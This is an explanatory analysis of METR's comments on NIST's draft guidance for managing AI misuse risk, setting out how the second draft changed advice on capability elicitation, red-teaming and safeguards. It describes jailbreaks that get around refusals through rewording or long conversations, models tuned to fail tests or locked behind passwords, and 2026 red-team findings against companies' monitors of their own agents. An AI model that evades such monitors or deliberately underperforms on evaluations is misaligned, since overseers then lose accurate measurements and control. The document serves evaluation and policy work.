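# METR's comments on NIST's draft guidance for managing AI misuse risk (NIST AI 800-1)

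## The draft guidance and METR's filing

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In September 2024 it sent the US government comments on *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2024), draft guidance about misuse risk, the risk that someone deliberately uses an AI model to cause harm. The U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) published the draft. AISI was the unit that worked on advanced AI within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's standards agency. It published a second draft in January 2025, so readers can compare what METR asked for with what AISI changed.

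METR's post about the filing, dated 8 September 2024, summarizes it in one line as "Suggestions for expanded guidance on capability elicitation and robust model safeguards". Capability elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test, by writing better prompts, giving it tools or training it further. Safeguards are measures meant to stop misuse, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or monitoring what users do with it. Searches did not find the filing's full text, so the one-line summary is the only firm evidence of what METR requested, and it gives no detail on either subject. It does not mention accountability, meaning the ways outsiders could check on a developer, though a summary that short may well leave things out.

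### Where the guidance came from

The guidance originated in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. In section 4.1(a)(ii), he directed the Secretary of Commerce to set guidelines that would enable AI developers to conduct red-teaming tests. A red team tries to defeat a system's safeguards so that its owner learns of the weaknesses before an attacker does. The same section called for guidelines on "assessing and managing the safety, security, and trustworthiness" of dual-use foundation models. AISI quoted the instruction in a footnote on the first page of the draft and interpreted it broadly. One of the draft's 21 practices covers red-teaming, and the rest cover matters such as planning, theft, monitoring and public reporting.

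The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), learns from broad data and works across many contexts. The model must also perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it performs very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health and safety. The order's examples include a model that makes it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and one that finds and exploits software flaws automatically. A model meets the definition even if it has safeguards meant to block the dangerous uses.

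AISI limited the draft to deliberate misuse. It covered weapons, cyberattacks and harms already happening, such as sexual images of children and of people who had not consented. It left out bias, factual errors and accidents. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) accepted that focus but noted a need for later guidance on accidents and on misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

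Following the guidance was optional. AISI called the first draft "guidelines" and presented its practices as examples, and it added the word "voluntary" to the opening sentence of the second draft. It wrote mainly for a model's initial developer, the company that first trains it, because it judged that this company has the most control over the model's capabilities, its safeguards and who gets access. In the second draft, AISI also cited a presidential memorandum on national security, dated 24 October 2024, as a reason for issuing the guidance. That second mandate became more important when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The Commerce Department renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

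### How the drafts work

Both drafts have the same skeleton. AISI set seven objectives for a developer, which in plain words are:

1. Work out in advance how people might misuse the model.
2. Plan how to manage that risk.
3. Protect the model from theft.
4. Measure how much the model could help someone do harm.
5. Release the model only once the risk is under control.
6. Watch for misuse after release, and respond to it.
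7. Tell the public and other interested parties about the risks and how the company handles them.

Each objective has several practices, and each practice has a list of recommendations and a list of suggested documentation. For example, in the first practice of the first draft, AISI suggested that a developer keep a list of threat profiles, each describing who might misuse the model and for what. The recommendations are to include the capability, the person or group, and the malicious task in each profile, and to consider asking outside experts what is missing. The suggested documentation is the list itself, an explanation of how the developer chose the profiles, and a record of which experts took part.

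AISI also accepted that other practices might achieve the same objective. It asked developers who used them to provide a similar level of documentation and explain why their approach was at least as good. Many of the recommendations begin with the word "consider", so following them requires very little. A request for "expanded guidance" could therefore mean a new practice, more recommendations under an existing one, stronger wording, or a technical appendix. METR's summary does not specify which of these METR wanted.

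The two subjects in that summary belong mostly to objectives 4 and 5. Objective 4 has one practice on measuring capabilities and another on red-teaming safeguards, while objective 5 covers the choice of safeguards and the decision to release. AISI kept all seven objectives in the second draft but reworded them. It changed the third most, to protection from "unauthorized access (if necessary)". The qualification suits developers of open models, who publish their models' weights (trained parameters) for anyone to download and so have no secret copy to protect.

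### METR's position in 2024

METR began as ARC Evals, a project inside the Alignment Research Center, and took its present name in December 2023. By the time it commented on AISI's draft, it had already worked closely with the companies the guidance was for. METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024), a letter of 11 October to another part of the Commerce Department, lists four models that METR had evaluated before release in partnership with their developers: OpenAI's GPT-4 and o1-preview, and Anthropic's Claude 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR called these evaluations exploratory. OpenAI released o1-preview a few days after METR submitted its comments to AISI.

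METR had also advised several leading developers on their safety frameworks, which are company policies for testing for severe risks and responding to them. In a later filing, METR wrote that these frameworks are meant to scale up precautions in proportion to a model's measured or forecast abilities. If a test understates what a model can do, the company will adopt weaker precautions than its own policy calls for, so an evaluator like METR has reason to care about elicitation.

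METR belonged to the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside organizations that NIST had set up, and AISI had cited METR's work before METR commented. In the first draft, AISI advised developers to consider leaving a margin of safety when they release a model, because attackers keep learning how to misuse and improve it afterwards. An endnote to that passage cites METR's *Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements*, which is about how much a model gains from improvements made after its main training.

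The October letter suggests that METR hoped the voluntary guidance would shape compulsory reports to the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security had proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their red-team results, and METR asked the bureau to specify that the results be "based on relevant guidance from NIST AI 800-1".

METR also suggested that the bureau might ask companies for the results of uplift studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help. It wanted companies to report how much time and experience the participants had, what scaffolding the model ran in (software that lets it use tools and work in steps), and whether the company had trained it not to refuse harmful requests. METR also suggested asking how often attackers' attempts to get harmful information out of the model succeeded despite its safeguards.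 These requests concern elicitation and safeguards, the same two topics as in METR's summary of its comments to AISI. The letter is good evidence of METR's thinking that autumn, but it went to a different office about a different rule and can't replace the missing text.

### The consultation and the second draft

The first draft came out on 26 July 2024, 270 days after the executive order. According to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, it was one of five products that the Commerce Department announced to mark the 270 days. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, called it AISI's first publication. Comments were due by 9 September, and METR published its post the day before. The filing from Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centered AI, is dated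 9 September and has the docket number 240802-0209.

AISI released the second draft on 15 January 2025 and took comments until 15 March. METR's list of updates has no entry for a second comment. Its entry for 15 March 2025 is about a different consultation, on the White House's AI Action Plan. METR could have filed a comment without posting about it, so the missing entry is only weak evidence that it did not comment on the second draft.

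In NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the announcement of the second draft, the agency reported feedback from more than 70 experts in industry, academia and civil society. It listed five main changes:

- a new appendix on ways of measuring misuse risk
- two long appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyber misuse
- more emphasis on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools
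- changes to make the guidance fit open models
- new material for other companies and groups in the AI supply chain, such as cloud providers, app stores and outside evaluators

Excluding endnotes, the document grew from about 19 pages to 58. AISI put nearly all of the new material in the appendices, including a passage on elicitation in the cyber appendix. The main text, which contains all seven objectives, grew from 17 pages to 21, while the number of practices fell from 21 to 20.

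NIST's list overlaps with METR's summary only on capability testing, through the measurement and cyber appendices. None of the five items is about making safeguards more robust or testing them more rigorously. But the list is a press summary, and AISI also revised its text on safeguards.

### How to judge METR's influence

In its announcement, NIST thanked the commenters as a group and answered none of them individually. A reply explaining which comments it had accepted and why would be the most direct evidence of influence. US agencies have to respond to significant comments when they make binding rules through public comment, but not when they issue voluntary guidance.

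The only remaining method is to compare the texts, and a match between a request and a revision doesn't show that the request caused the revision. At least one other group, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), asked for something similar at the same time. Its response to the first draft called for developers to assess a model together with the tools it might have available, which is close to METR's interest in elicitation.

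The guidance's treatment of a model's life cycle shows how hard it is to credit a change to a particular commenter. IAPS had recommended reorganizing the objectives to follow a model from before training to the aftermath of incidents. AISI kept its seven objectives but added a diagram that places them around the life-cycle stages. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) lists more detail on timelines across the life cycle among the changes in line with the center's earlier feedback. Both groups could reasonably see their comments reflected in the second draft, but neither could show that AISI had acted on them.

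Even where AISI moved in METR's direction, it was also weighing requests from other commenters to ask less of developers. SIIA asked AISI to label practices "aspirational" if there was no technical guidance yet for carrying them out. In a footnote added to the second draft, AISI acknowledged that some objectives may not be fully achievable given the state of the science, and that the practices may then serve mainly to make progress toward them.

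Citations are somewhat better evidence, because they at least show what AISI's staff had read. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) cites METR's work in three endnotes, up from one in the first draft. The new references are to METR's guidelines for capability elicitation and to Vivaria, its software for running evaluations. Both were already public, so AISI could have found them without the filing, as it had found METR's work on post-training enhancements before the first draft.

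AISI had also gained its own testing experience by the time it revised the guidance. In November and December 2024, NIST published accounts of pre-deployment tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and AISI cited both in the second draft. After spending weeks trying to get the best performance out of these models, AISI's staff may well have decided on their own that the guidance needed more on elicitation. Distinguishing METR's influence from this explanation would require a request that only METR had made and that was specific enough to recognize in the revision. A one-line summary is too general for that.

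## Measuring what a model can do

The result of a capability test depends partly on how hard the testers tried. A model may fail a task because it lacks the skill, but also because a bug cut off its instructions, it had no suitable tools, or it was trained to refuse. People who want to misuse a model have a strong incentive to fix such problems. The "elicitation gap" is the difference between what evaluators got a model to do and what a determined user could get it to do.

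A low score is weaker evidence of what a model can do than a high score, because a model that fails a task in one setup might complete it in another. A model that completes a task can do it, provided it hadn't seen the answer in training.

Attackers can improve on the evaluators' results without repeating a model's costly main training. Davidson (2023) used the term "post-training enhancements" for techniques that improve a model after its initial development. Examples include teaching a model to browse the web, asking it to think step by step, and training it further on data chosen for one task.

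### METR's elicitation procedure

METR published guidelines for elicitation in March 2024, six months before it commented on the first draft. They are a good indication of what METR meant by "elicitation" that year, although it may have asked for something different in its comments.

In the guidelines, METR (2024) gave three reasons for actively eliciting a model's abilities instead of only testing it as it stands. Thieves or employees might modify the model, as might users if it is open. Even if nobody can modify it, large numbers of users will try many prompts and tools, and evaluators can't easily predict the best result they will get. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the specific tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability, and active elicitation makes such cheating harder.

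The procedure needs two sets of tasks. Evaluators try to improve the model's performance on a development set, then score it on a separate test set, so that they don't tune the system to the tasks used to score it.

Evaluators begin with a basic attempt, in which they fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to follow instructions and use tools competently, and put it in the best scaffolding available. At a minimum, METR wanted the model to be able to reason in writing, run commands on a computer and see the output, and manage tasks too long to fit in the text it can process at once. If evaluators have several versions of the model or scaffolding, they should use the one that performs best.

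Next, they study the failures on the development set and sort them into three types:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are a bug that truncates the instructions and an agent that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of its budget left.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when a model reasons incorrectly about a tricky technical concept.
- Tradeoffs have an easy fix for one task that might cause trouble on another. An agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of budget, for example, but careful checking is useful elsewhere.

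How evaluators handle a failure depends on its type. They must address every spurious failure, even on the test set, by fixing the problem and rerunning the task, patching the error and continuing, or counting the run as a success. They try in good faith to reduce real failures on the development set, but leave those on the test set uncorrected. For tradeoffs, they can either correct the failures on the test set or work on them beforehand and accept any that remain.

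METR classed ethical refusals as spurious failures, because a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove them. A model that refuses every question about pathogens could therefore still get a high capability score, and its developer would have to test separately how robust the refusals are.

Evaluators can stop working on the development set once they have dealt with all the spurious failures and either every major type of failure or the top five causes. After the final test, they look for warning signs. Widely varying scores on repeated runs, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on a ten-point task, may mean something is wrong with the task or the setup. Poor results on easy tasks may mean elicitation was weak. METR also suggested trying the whole procedure on a familiar model such as GPT-4, or on a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained to show an ability only when the prompt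 contains a password.

Finally, the evaluators write a report and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team later tries to beat their score so that outsiders can check this claim.

METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation using this procedure, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It designed them mainly for tests of autonomous capabilities, though it thought they could apply to other kinds. In its wider guide to evaluations, METR noted that the procedure may overestimate a model's capabilities if evaluators wrongly treat some failures as spurious.

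### How much others could still add

Even careful evaluators will miss ways to improve a model's performance, so they need to allow for improvements that others might make. METR (2024) tried to estimate the size of these improvements in *Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements*. It built agents from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and ran them on 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers, easy hacking puzzles and questions that required web research.

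METR started with a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, in simple scaffolding that could only run code and commands. It succeeded on about 5% of the tasks. OpenAI's June 2023 release of GPT-4 reached 30% in the same scaffolding. METR then improved the prompts and added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. The most elaborate agent proposed eight actions at each step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best one. This agent succeeded on 38% of the tasks.

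OpenAI's work improved performance about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffolding. Testing a model before its developer has trained it to follow instructions could therefore understate its abilities by roughly a model generation. METR's own gain of 8 percentage points was not statistically significant. METR took this as tentative evidence that dramatic improvements are hard to achieve once a developer has competently fine-tuned a model, but it still expected "substantial headroom to remain".

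The estimates may be too low. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited service, and someone with the weights might have done better. The tasks were not particularly dangerous, so OpenAI may already have made most of the easy improvements on tasks like them. On the other hand, METR chose some task families because a similar agent had already had some success on them, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. The figures describe models from 2023 and don't establish 8 points as a standard allowance for later ones.

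Two publicly available agent programs, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent with the same model, so evaluators can easily lower a model's score by accident.

In a third document from March 2024, an example protocol for testing autonomous capabilities, METR (2024) made the allowance part of the decision about a model. A developer measures the model's score, adjusts it for further elicitation or a larger training run, and compares the adjusted score with a threshold. The adjustment depends on the developer's plans. Before publishing the weights, for example, the developer needs to consider what other people could achieve by fine-tuning the model.

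Under the protocol's scoring formula, even a modest allowance can matter a lot. METR sorted tasks into levels numbered from 0, and tasks at each level take a person about four times as long as those at the level below. The developer adds the model's success rates across all levels to get L, then calculates a time horizon in hours, H = 4^L / 60. In one of METR's examples, the success rates are 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, then 0 at all higher levels. They add up to 3.34, which gives a horizon of about 1.7 hours.

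Because L is an exponent, better elicitation that raises L by only 0.5 doubles the horizon. METR thought a model with a measured horizon under one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe through autonomous action. A model measured at 40 minutes would be below that threshold, but raising L by 0.5 would increase its horizon to 80 minutes.

### What AISI changed

AISI had already recognized the elicitation gap in the first draft. Practice 4.1, on measuring capabilities, included advice in July 2024 from the U.S. AI Safety Institute to test well-optimized systems and account for what an attacker might add. In January 2025, the U.S. AI Safety Institute rewrote that advice and split it into two recommendations. The main differences are:

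| Subject | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Test systems "reasonably optimized for performance" (4.1.6) | "Maximize model performance" through prompts, scaffolding, fine-tuning or other means (4.1.4) |
| Attacker's access | The attacker has the weights and can connect the model to other tools (4.1.6) | No particular level of access |
| Remaining gap | "Explicitly account for the uncertainty" it introduces (4.1.6) | Account for it when interpreting results (4.1.5) |
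| Timing | Consider periodic tests during development if forecasts are uncertain and the risk may be significant (1.3.4) | Test during training, after training and as part of a larger system (4.1.1) |
| Proxy tasks | Allow for real capabilities that exceed the proxy result (4.1.5) | No equivalent recommendation in Practice 4.1 |

"Maximize" is a stronger instruction than "reasonably optimized", and AISI now names the methods. The mention of fine-tuning is especially useful, because a developer that relies on prompts alone may mistake a model's refusal for an inability. AISI's advice on timing is also firmer. It now recommends regular testing in general, which was previously an option for developers with uncertain forecasts.

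But AISI also removed two things that had made the first draft cautious. One was the assumption that the attacker has the model's weights. A developer that keeps its weights private could now assume a weaker attacker in its capability tests, even though someone who stole the weights could fine-tune the model freely. AISI still asked developers to consider attackers who have the weights, but in its guidance on red-teaming.

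The other was the warning about proxy tasks, the safer or cheaper tests that developers use in place of dangerous ones. A proxy can be harder than the real task in some respects, so a model that fails the proxy may still succeed at the real task. The first draft also suggested that developers address this possibility in their documentation, while AISI's second draft suggested only that they address "uncertainties and limitations". Both drafts' lists of general challenges include an example of the opposite error, in which a cheap benchmark suggests a danger that more realistic tests don't confirm.

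Neither version of Practice 4.1 lists the amount of elicitation effort among the suggested documentation. AISI asked for a description detailed enough to reproduce each evaluation, and in the second draft it gave prompts and inference parameters (settings for running the model) as examples. It did not mention scaffolding, fine-tuning or the time spent on improvements. Without these details, a reader can't easily tell whether a poor result reflects the model's limits or too little effort to draw out its abilities. METR had asked for this kind of detail in its October 2024 letter.

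### The new appendices

In Appendix C of the second draft, AISI catalogued tests by setting, from written questions to work in a physical laboratory, and by grading method. It also distinguished tests of a model working alone from uplift studies, and tests that closely match a dangerous task from tests that only require similar skills.

The reasoning behind some of these tests depends heavily on elicitation. AISI advised that if a model fails at something much simpler than the dangerous task, it probably can't do the dangerous task either. That follows only if the evaluators gave the model a fair chance at the simpler task. Appendix C has no procedure to ensure this, though AISI noted there that giving a model tools may show more accurately how it would perform in realistic conditions.

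AISI cited METR's guidelines in the elicitation passage of Appendix E, on cyber misuse. It suggested that organizations use a development set separate from the test set, try different prompts and agent designs, review transcripts to address the causes of failure, and select the scaffolding that performs best. These steps closely match the first half of METR's procedure and are the clearest example of AISI using METR's published work in the second draft.

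AISI left out much of the detail. Appendix E does not separate spurious failures from real ones, and it has no stopping rule or final declaration. It does say that organizations can estimate how much further elicitation might add after release, and can raise that estimate if existing scaffolding may not suit a very different kind of model. AISI conceded that evaluators can't recreate everything users will try after release, and that the field still needs better ways to estimate the effect.

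Appendix D, on chemical and biological misuse, has no comparable procedure but gives related advice. AISI suggested that tests give models the tools human experts use and more computing time to reason or make repeated attempts. It reported that in joint tests with its British counterpart, models did better on DNA and protein tasks when they could run Python and use biology software. It also advised organizations to be cautious when results conflict and to avoid wrongly concluding that a model lacks a dangerous capability. This advice supplies some of the caution missing from Practice 4.1, but only for chemistry and biology.

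A developer worried about fraud or sexual images of children would not find the steps from Appendix E in an appendix for its own area. AISI could have put them in Practice 4.1, since using a development set and reviewing transcripts are not specific to hacking.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a developer tests a model on 200 hacking tasks and sets an alarm level of 40%, at or above which it will treat the model as dangerous and require strong safeguards. The model scores 20% with plain prompts and 45% after the developer improves the prompts and scaffolding and fine-tunes the model.

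A developer that stopped at 20% would be following neither draft, because plain prompts are hardly "reasonably optimized", let alone the maximum. If the developer did all the work and reached 45%, it would conclude under either draft that the model had crossed the alarm level. It would also have to consider whether an attacker with more time or money could do better.

The wording matters more if the developer stops partway, at 35%. Under the first draft, the developer could argue that its effort was reasonable and that the model was below the alarm level, provided it explicitly accounted for the remaining uncertainty. Under the second, it would have more trouble explaining why it stopped while further work was still raising the score. Under both drafts it would need an allowance for the gap, but AISI provided no method for calculating one. Adding the 8 points from METR's 2024 study would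 bring the score to 43%, but a result from general tasks on GPT-4 is a poor basis for judging another model's hacking ability.

The developer also has to account for sampling error. If the 200 tasks are independent, the 95% confidence interval around a score of 35% runs from about 28% to 42%, which includes the alarm level. Under METR's example protocol, a developer that wants 95% confidence that its model is below a threshold should either rerun the tasks until the whole interval is below it, with a correction for stopping early, or treat the model as above the threshold. Neither version of AISI's Practice 4.1 includes such a rule.

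### Was the science ready?

Other groups also commented on the draft. MIRI welcomed AISI's effort to make developers consider the challenges of measuring misuse risk. The Frontier Model Forum (2024), an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, wanted the guidance to be consistent with other federal documents, such as NIST's general framework for AI risk.

SIIA raised the main objection to firmer guidance, asking for "aspirational" labels because of the current limits of measuring misuse risk. The objection has some merit for elicitation, since METR described its own guidelines as guesses. If AISI had turned them into a detailed standard, developers might have spent time following steps that nobody had validated.

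However, some technical guidance on elicitation did exist, and AISI considered it good enough to use in Appendix E. The whole document was voluntary, so AISI could have offered the same steps for every kind of misuse and labeled them provisional. Instead, it added a recommendation to Practice 4.1 that developers account for the immaturity of some measurement methods and update their evaluations as the science improves, which is sensible but doesn't cover how to begin.

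Even specialists can struggle to measure a model's capabilities. When METR tested o1-preview around the time of its filing, it could not confidently put an upper limit on what the model could do. Small changes to the scaffolding had improved performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. Evaluators in that position can't honestly say they know of no easy way to get a much better result.

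Having more time for testing would help, which is a reason to start well before a model is ready for release. In January 2025, the month NIST published its second draft, METR argued that testing only before release is inadequate.

The UK government's AI Security Institute, which ran joint tests with AISI, has developed its own elicitation checklist. Its evaluators look for and fix glaring failures, make sure the model uses external tools properly, and try all the prompting techniques that might improve its performance. The institute treats the more intuitive parts of the work as evolving norms, which a working group coordinates. It also uses elicitation experiments to relate a model's capabilities to the skills and resources of different kinds of attackers. Evaluators can then report what a novice could get from a model and what an expert could, and developers can judge the elicitation gap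 separately for each threat profile.

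## Testing whether safeguards hold

A model's safeguards against a dangerous task hardly matter if it can't help with that task even after evaluators have worked hard to improve its performance, but otherwise the case for releasing it depends on them. The U.S. AI Safety Institute used this reasoning in both drafts. In July 2024, it advised developers to widen access to a model only when they were adequately managing its misuse risk.

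To be robust, a safeguard has to withstand people with as much time, skill and access as real attackers have, not just casual users. IAPS urged NIST to recommend "adversary simulation" in its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, a comment in a separate consultation. In this kind of test, testers realistically imitate persistent, highly motivated attackers with ample resources. IAPS also wanted to keep a single cause from defeating several layers of defense at once. For example, a filter built from the same model it protects might miss the same disguised requests that the model does.

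Whether safeguards hold depends heavily on the user's level of access to the model. An ordinary customer uses a model through the company's website or its API (an interface for other software), where the company can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. A customer who can also fine-tune the model through the API may be able to weaken its refusals. Someone who has the weights can run the model with no filter or monitoring. In both drafts, AISI advised developers to find the lowest level of access at which a red team succeeds.

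### What METR wanted

On safeguards, METR's summary of its filing mentions only "expanded guidance" on "robust model safeguards". METR's October 2024 letter to the Bureau of Industry and Security, about a different rule, is more specific. Its table of suggested measurements has a separate row for robustness, where METR proposed measuring the success rate of manual or automated attacks on HarmBench, a public set of tests for harmful requests. A footnote cites Li's 2024 paper *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. A jailbreak gets a model to do what its developer trained it not to do. METR was probably thinking of people who keep trying over a whole conversation, as well as programs that send one prompt at a time.

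Even a success rate of zero can be misleading. Suppose a red team makes 300 independent attempts and they all fail. At 95% confidence, the true success rate could still be as high as 1% per attempt. An attacker who also made 300 attempts at that rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). Real attackers also learn from their failures and share what works. A red team's failure is therefore reassuring only if the team tried much harder than any one attacker would.

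AISI dealt with part of this problem in both drafts. It advised developers to compare the red team's expertise, resources and time with an attacker's, and to consider making up for any gap by giving the team more access or splitting the task into easier parts.

### The burden of proof

In recommendation 4.2.1 of the first draft, AISI said that before concluding that an attacker is unlikely to be able to misuse a model, the developer should verify that an adequately resourced red team "is unable to misuse the model" or complete a related proxy task in realistic conditions. In the second draft, AISI asked developers to "evaluate whether" such a team can do either.

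The exercise is much the same, but AISI no longer ties a particular result to the conclusion that misuse is unlikely. A developer whose red team partly succeeded would clearly have failed the earlier condition. Under the revised wording, that developer has carried out the evaluation and can argue about what the result means.

The change is partly defensible because "verify" required more certainty than testing can provide. Red-teaming can reveal that a safeguard fails but can't prove that it will hold. AISI could have solved this problem by asking for strong evidence that a capable team had failed to break the safeguard. Instead it removed the condition, which moved the guidance away from METR's aim.

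AISI also moved toward METR's aim by adding a rule to the same recommendation. Developers should now make sure that any proxy task is at least as easy as the real outcome, counting any difficulty the safeguards add. If a team fails at the proxy task, that is then some evidence that attackers would fail to achieve the real outcome. With this rule, AISI restored for safeguards some of the caution about proxies that it removed from its advice on capability tests.

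*Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind AI evaluations, sets the stricter requirement that success at the proxy must be necessary for success at the dangerous task. Even if a proxy is easy, an attacker may not need to do it. For example, a red team's failure to get a dangerous answer past a chatbot's filter is little evidence that a thief who runs the model without the filter would also fail. The paper accepts that developers might justify the assumption for misuse, provided the evaluators understand the possible methods of attack as well as the attackers do.

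### Who should do the testing

In the first draft, AISI advised developers to rely on outside experts who were "meaningfully independent" and had no incentives that conflicted with the red team's goal. In the second, AISI advised them to choose a team for its ability to succeed, and listed independence as one factor alongside expertise, diversity of perspectives and a lack of conflicting incentives. A developer could now use its own employees and still follow the recommendation.

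This flexibility is practical because employees know the system well and can start testing early, and few outsiders know enough about subjects like biological weapons. But employees may also want the product to ship, and if they hope to find no problems, they can easily stop testing too soon.

Two exercises from 2026 show that outsiders can find weaknesses quickly. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and had found several novel vulnerabilities. In October, it reported a similar three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, who also found several new weaknesses. These systems are meant to detect misbehavior by the companies' own agents, so the results are only indirect evidence about safeguards against misuse by customers.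 Still, a serious attacker could put in much more effort than one or two people working for three weeks.

METR's summary doesn't mention testers' independence, and METR, as an outside evaluator, has a stake in whether it is required. Even so, making independence optional weakens the evidence that a safeguard is robust, so this revision also moved away from METR's aim.

AISI made several smaller changes to its advice on testing safeguards:

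| Subject | First draft | Second draft | Relative to METR's aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before relying on a safeguard | "Reliable evidence" (5.2.2) | "Evidence", such as red-team results and the record of safeguards on similar models (5.1.1) | Neither: a weaker standard but more specific advice |
| Red team's success | A goal specified in advance (4.2.2) | A defined task and a performance metric (4.2.3) | Toward |
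| How long results stay valid | State the period they apply to (4.2.9) | Consider what may become public and how quickly the developer could fix a disclosed flaw (4.2.9) | Neither |
| Suggested documentation | Results at varying levels of access, and the team's strategies | A high-level summary of results, with the team's own interpretation | Slightly away |

### Brittle safeguards

AISI's first draft listed the lack of good methods for evaluating safeguards among its key challenges. The second draft added that safeguards themselves are "often underdeveloped and brittle", because a model trained to decline harmful requests will often comply if someone rewords them or adds text. This moves toward METR's aim, since it gives developers a reason to doubt their safeguards until they have tested them. MIRI had asked for measures to test whether safeguards are adequate, which are harder to provide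 than a warning that many are not.

AISI also suggested that developers consider testing a model with and without safeguards, and as part of a larger product. This is a step toward METR's aim because it helps developers tell whether a model is refusing a task or is unable to do it.

Suppose two models each complete 5% of a set of dangerous tasks with their safeguards on. Without safeguards, one completes 6% and the other 60%. The first model is only slightly more capable of these tasks without its safeguards, but the second is safe only while its safeguards hold. A new jailbreak or a theft of the weights could suddenly make it far more dangerous, so its developer needs much stronger evidence from red-teaming. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that companies should publish results both with and without safeguards. AISI only suggests that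 they "consider" obtaining them.

### Deciding whether to release

When the evidence isn't good enough, the developer has to change its plans. In Practice 5.3 of the first draft, titled "Only pursue deployments where misuse risk is adequately managed", AISI advised developers to determine whether a deployment should be "modified, delayed, or canceled". In the second draft, AISI retitled the practice "Adopt appropriate deployment strategies based on misuse risk assessments" and no longer mentioned canceling a deployment.

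AISI made a similar change to Appendix B, its table of possible safeguards and other mitigations. Where no available safeguard is sufficient, the first draft includes the option to "not develop the model at all". The second draft replaces this with the option to delay development. This change moved the guidance further from MIRI's request for red lines, limits that developers should not cross.

The difference may be small in practice, because a developer can delay a release indefinitely and AISI still suggested that developers document why they judged the risk to be adequately managed. The revision doesn't affect METR's aim of more guidance on making safeguards robust, but it does make a failed test seem less serious.

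AISI also expanded its advice on staged release, in which a developer gives a small group of users access first and gradually adds more. The first draft had a single line about this in Appendix B. The second has a separate row in the table, with the example of working with cybersecurity professionals to fix bugs before a wide release. In Practice 5.3, AISI also suggested considering ways to deploy a model that produce real-world evidence without significant risk of misuse. These changes move toward METR's aim, because developers can find weaknesses in their safeguards while fewer people can exploit them.

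Anthropic later took this approach with Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, it limited access to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

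On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), described safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. In April, Anthropic could limit misuse largely by choosing who got access, and this restricted stage gave defenders about two months to prepare. After the June launch, it depended much more on its safeguards to recognize dangerous requests from the general public.

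### Models anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't keep filters, monitoring or refusals in place. Measures that change what information the model contains are more likely to last. AISI listed two measures in both versions of Appendix B: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, and training the model so that safeguards are harder to remove. The second draft also expanded the advice on unlearning, which tries to reduce the harmful information in a trained model.

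The first draft's red-team condition was especially demanding for open models, because a model with a dangerous capability will probably fail it if the red team has the weights. Stanford HAI supported the draft overall but asked AISI to affirm that the guidance should not dissuade developers from open release "absent evidence of marginal risk". SIIA warned that overly stringent recommendations could stifle open-source work. The Frontier Model Forum wanted the guidance to be consistent with a report on open-weight models from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency.

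The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, also sent detailed comments. It later wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations, and AISI did revise the text in ways that suit open developers. The most important revision concerns marginal risk. In the first draft, AISI already advised developers to compare the help a model gives an attacker with the help available from other tools. In the second, AISI put the idea in the statement of scope, so that the whole document applies to "the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces".

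The argument for this approach is that withholding a model protects few people if criminals can already download an equally capable one, while researchers and small companies lose a useful tool. The main difficulty is choosing a baseline. If each new model is compared only with the one before it, every release can look acceptable even though the total risk keeps growing. AISI advised developers to update their assessments as conditions change but set no fixed point of comparison. Mistakes are also hard to correct, because developers can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

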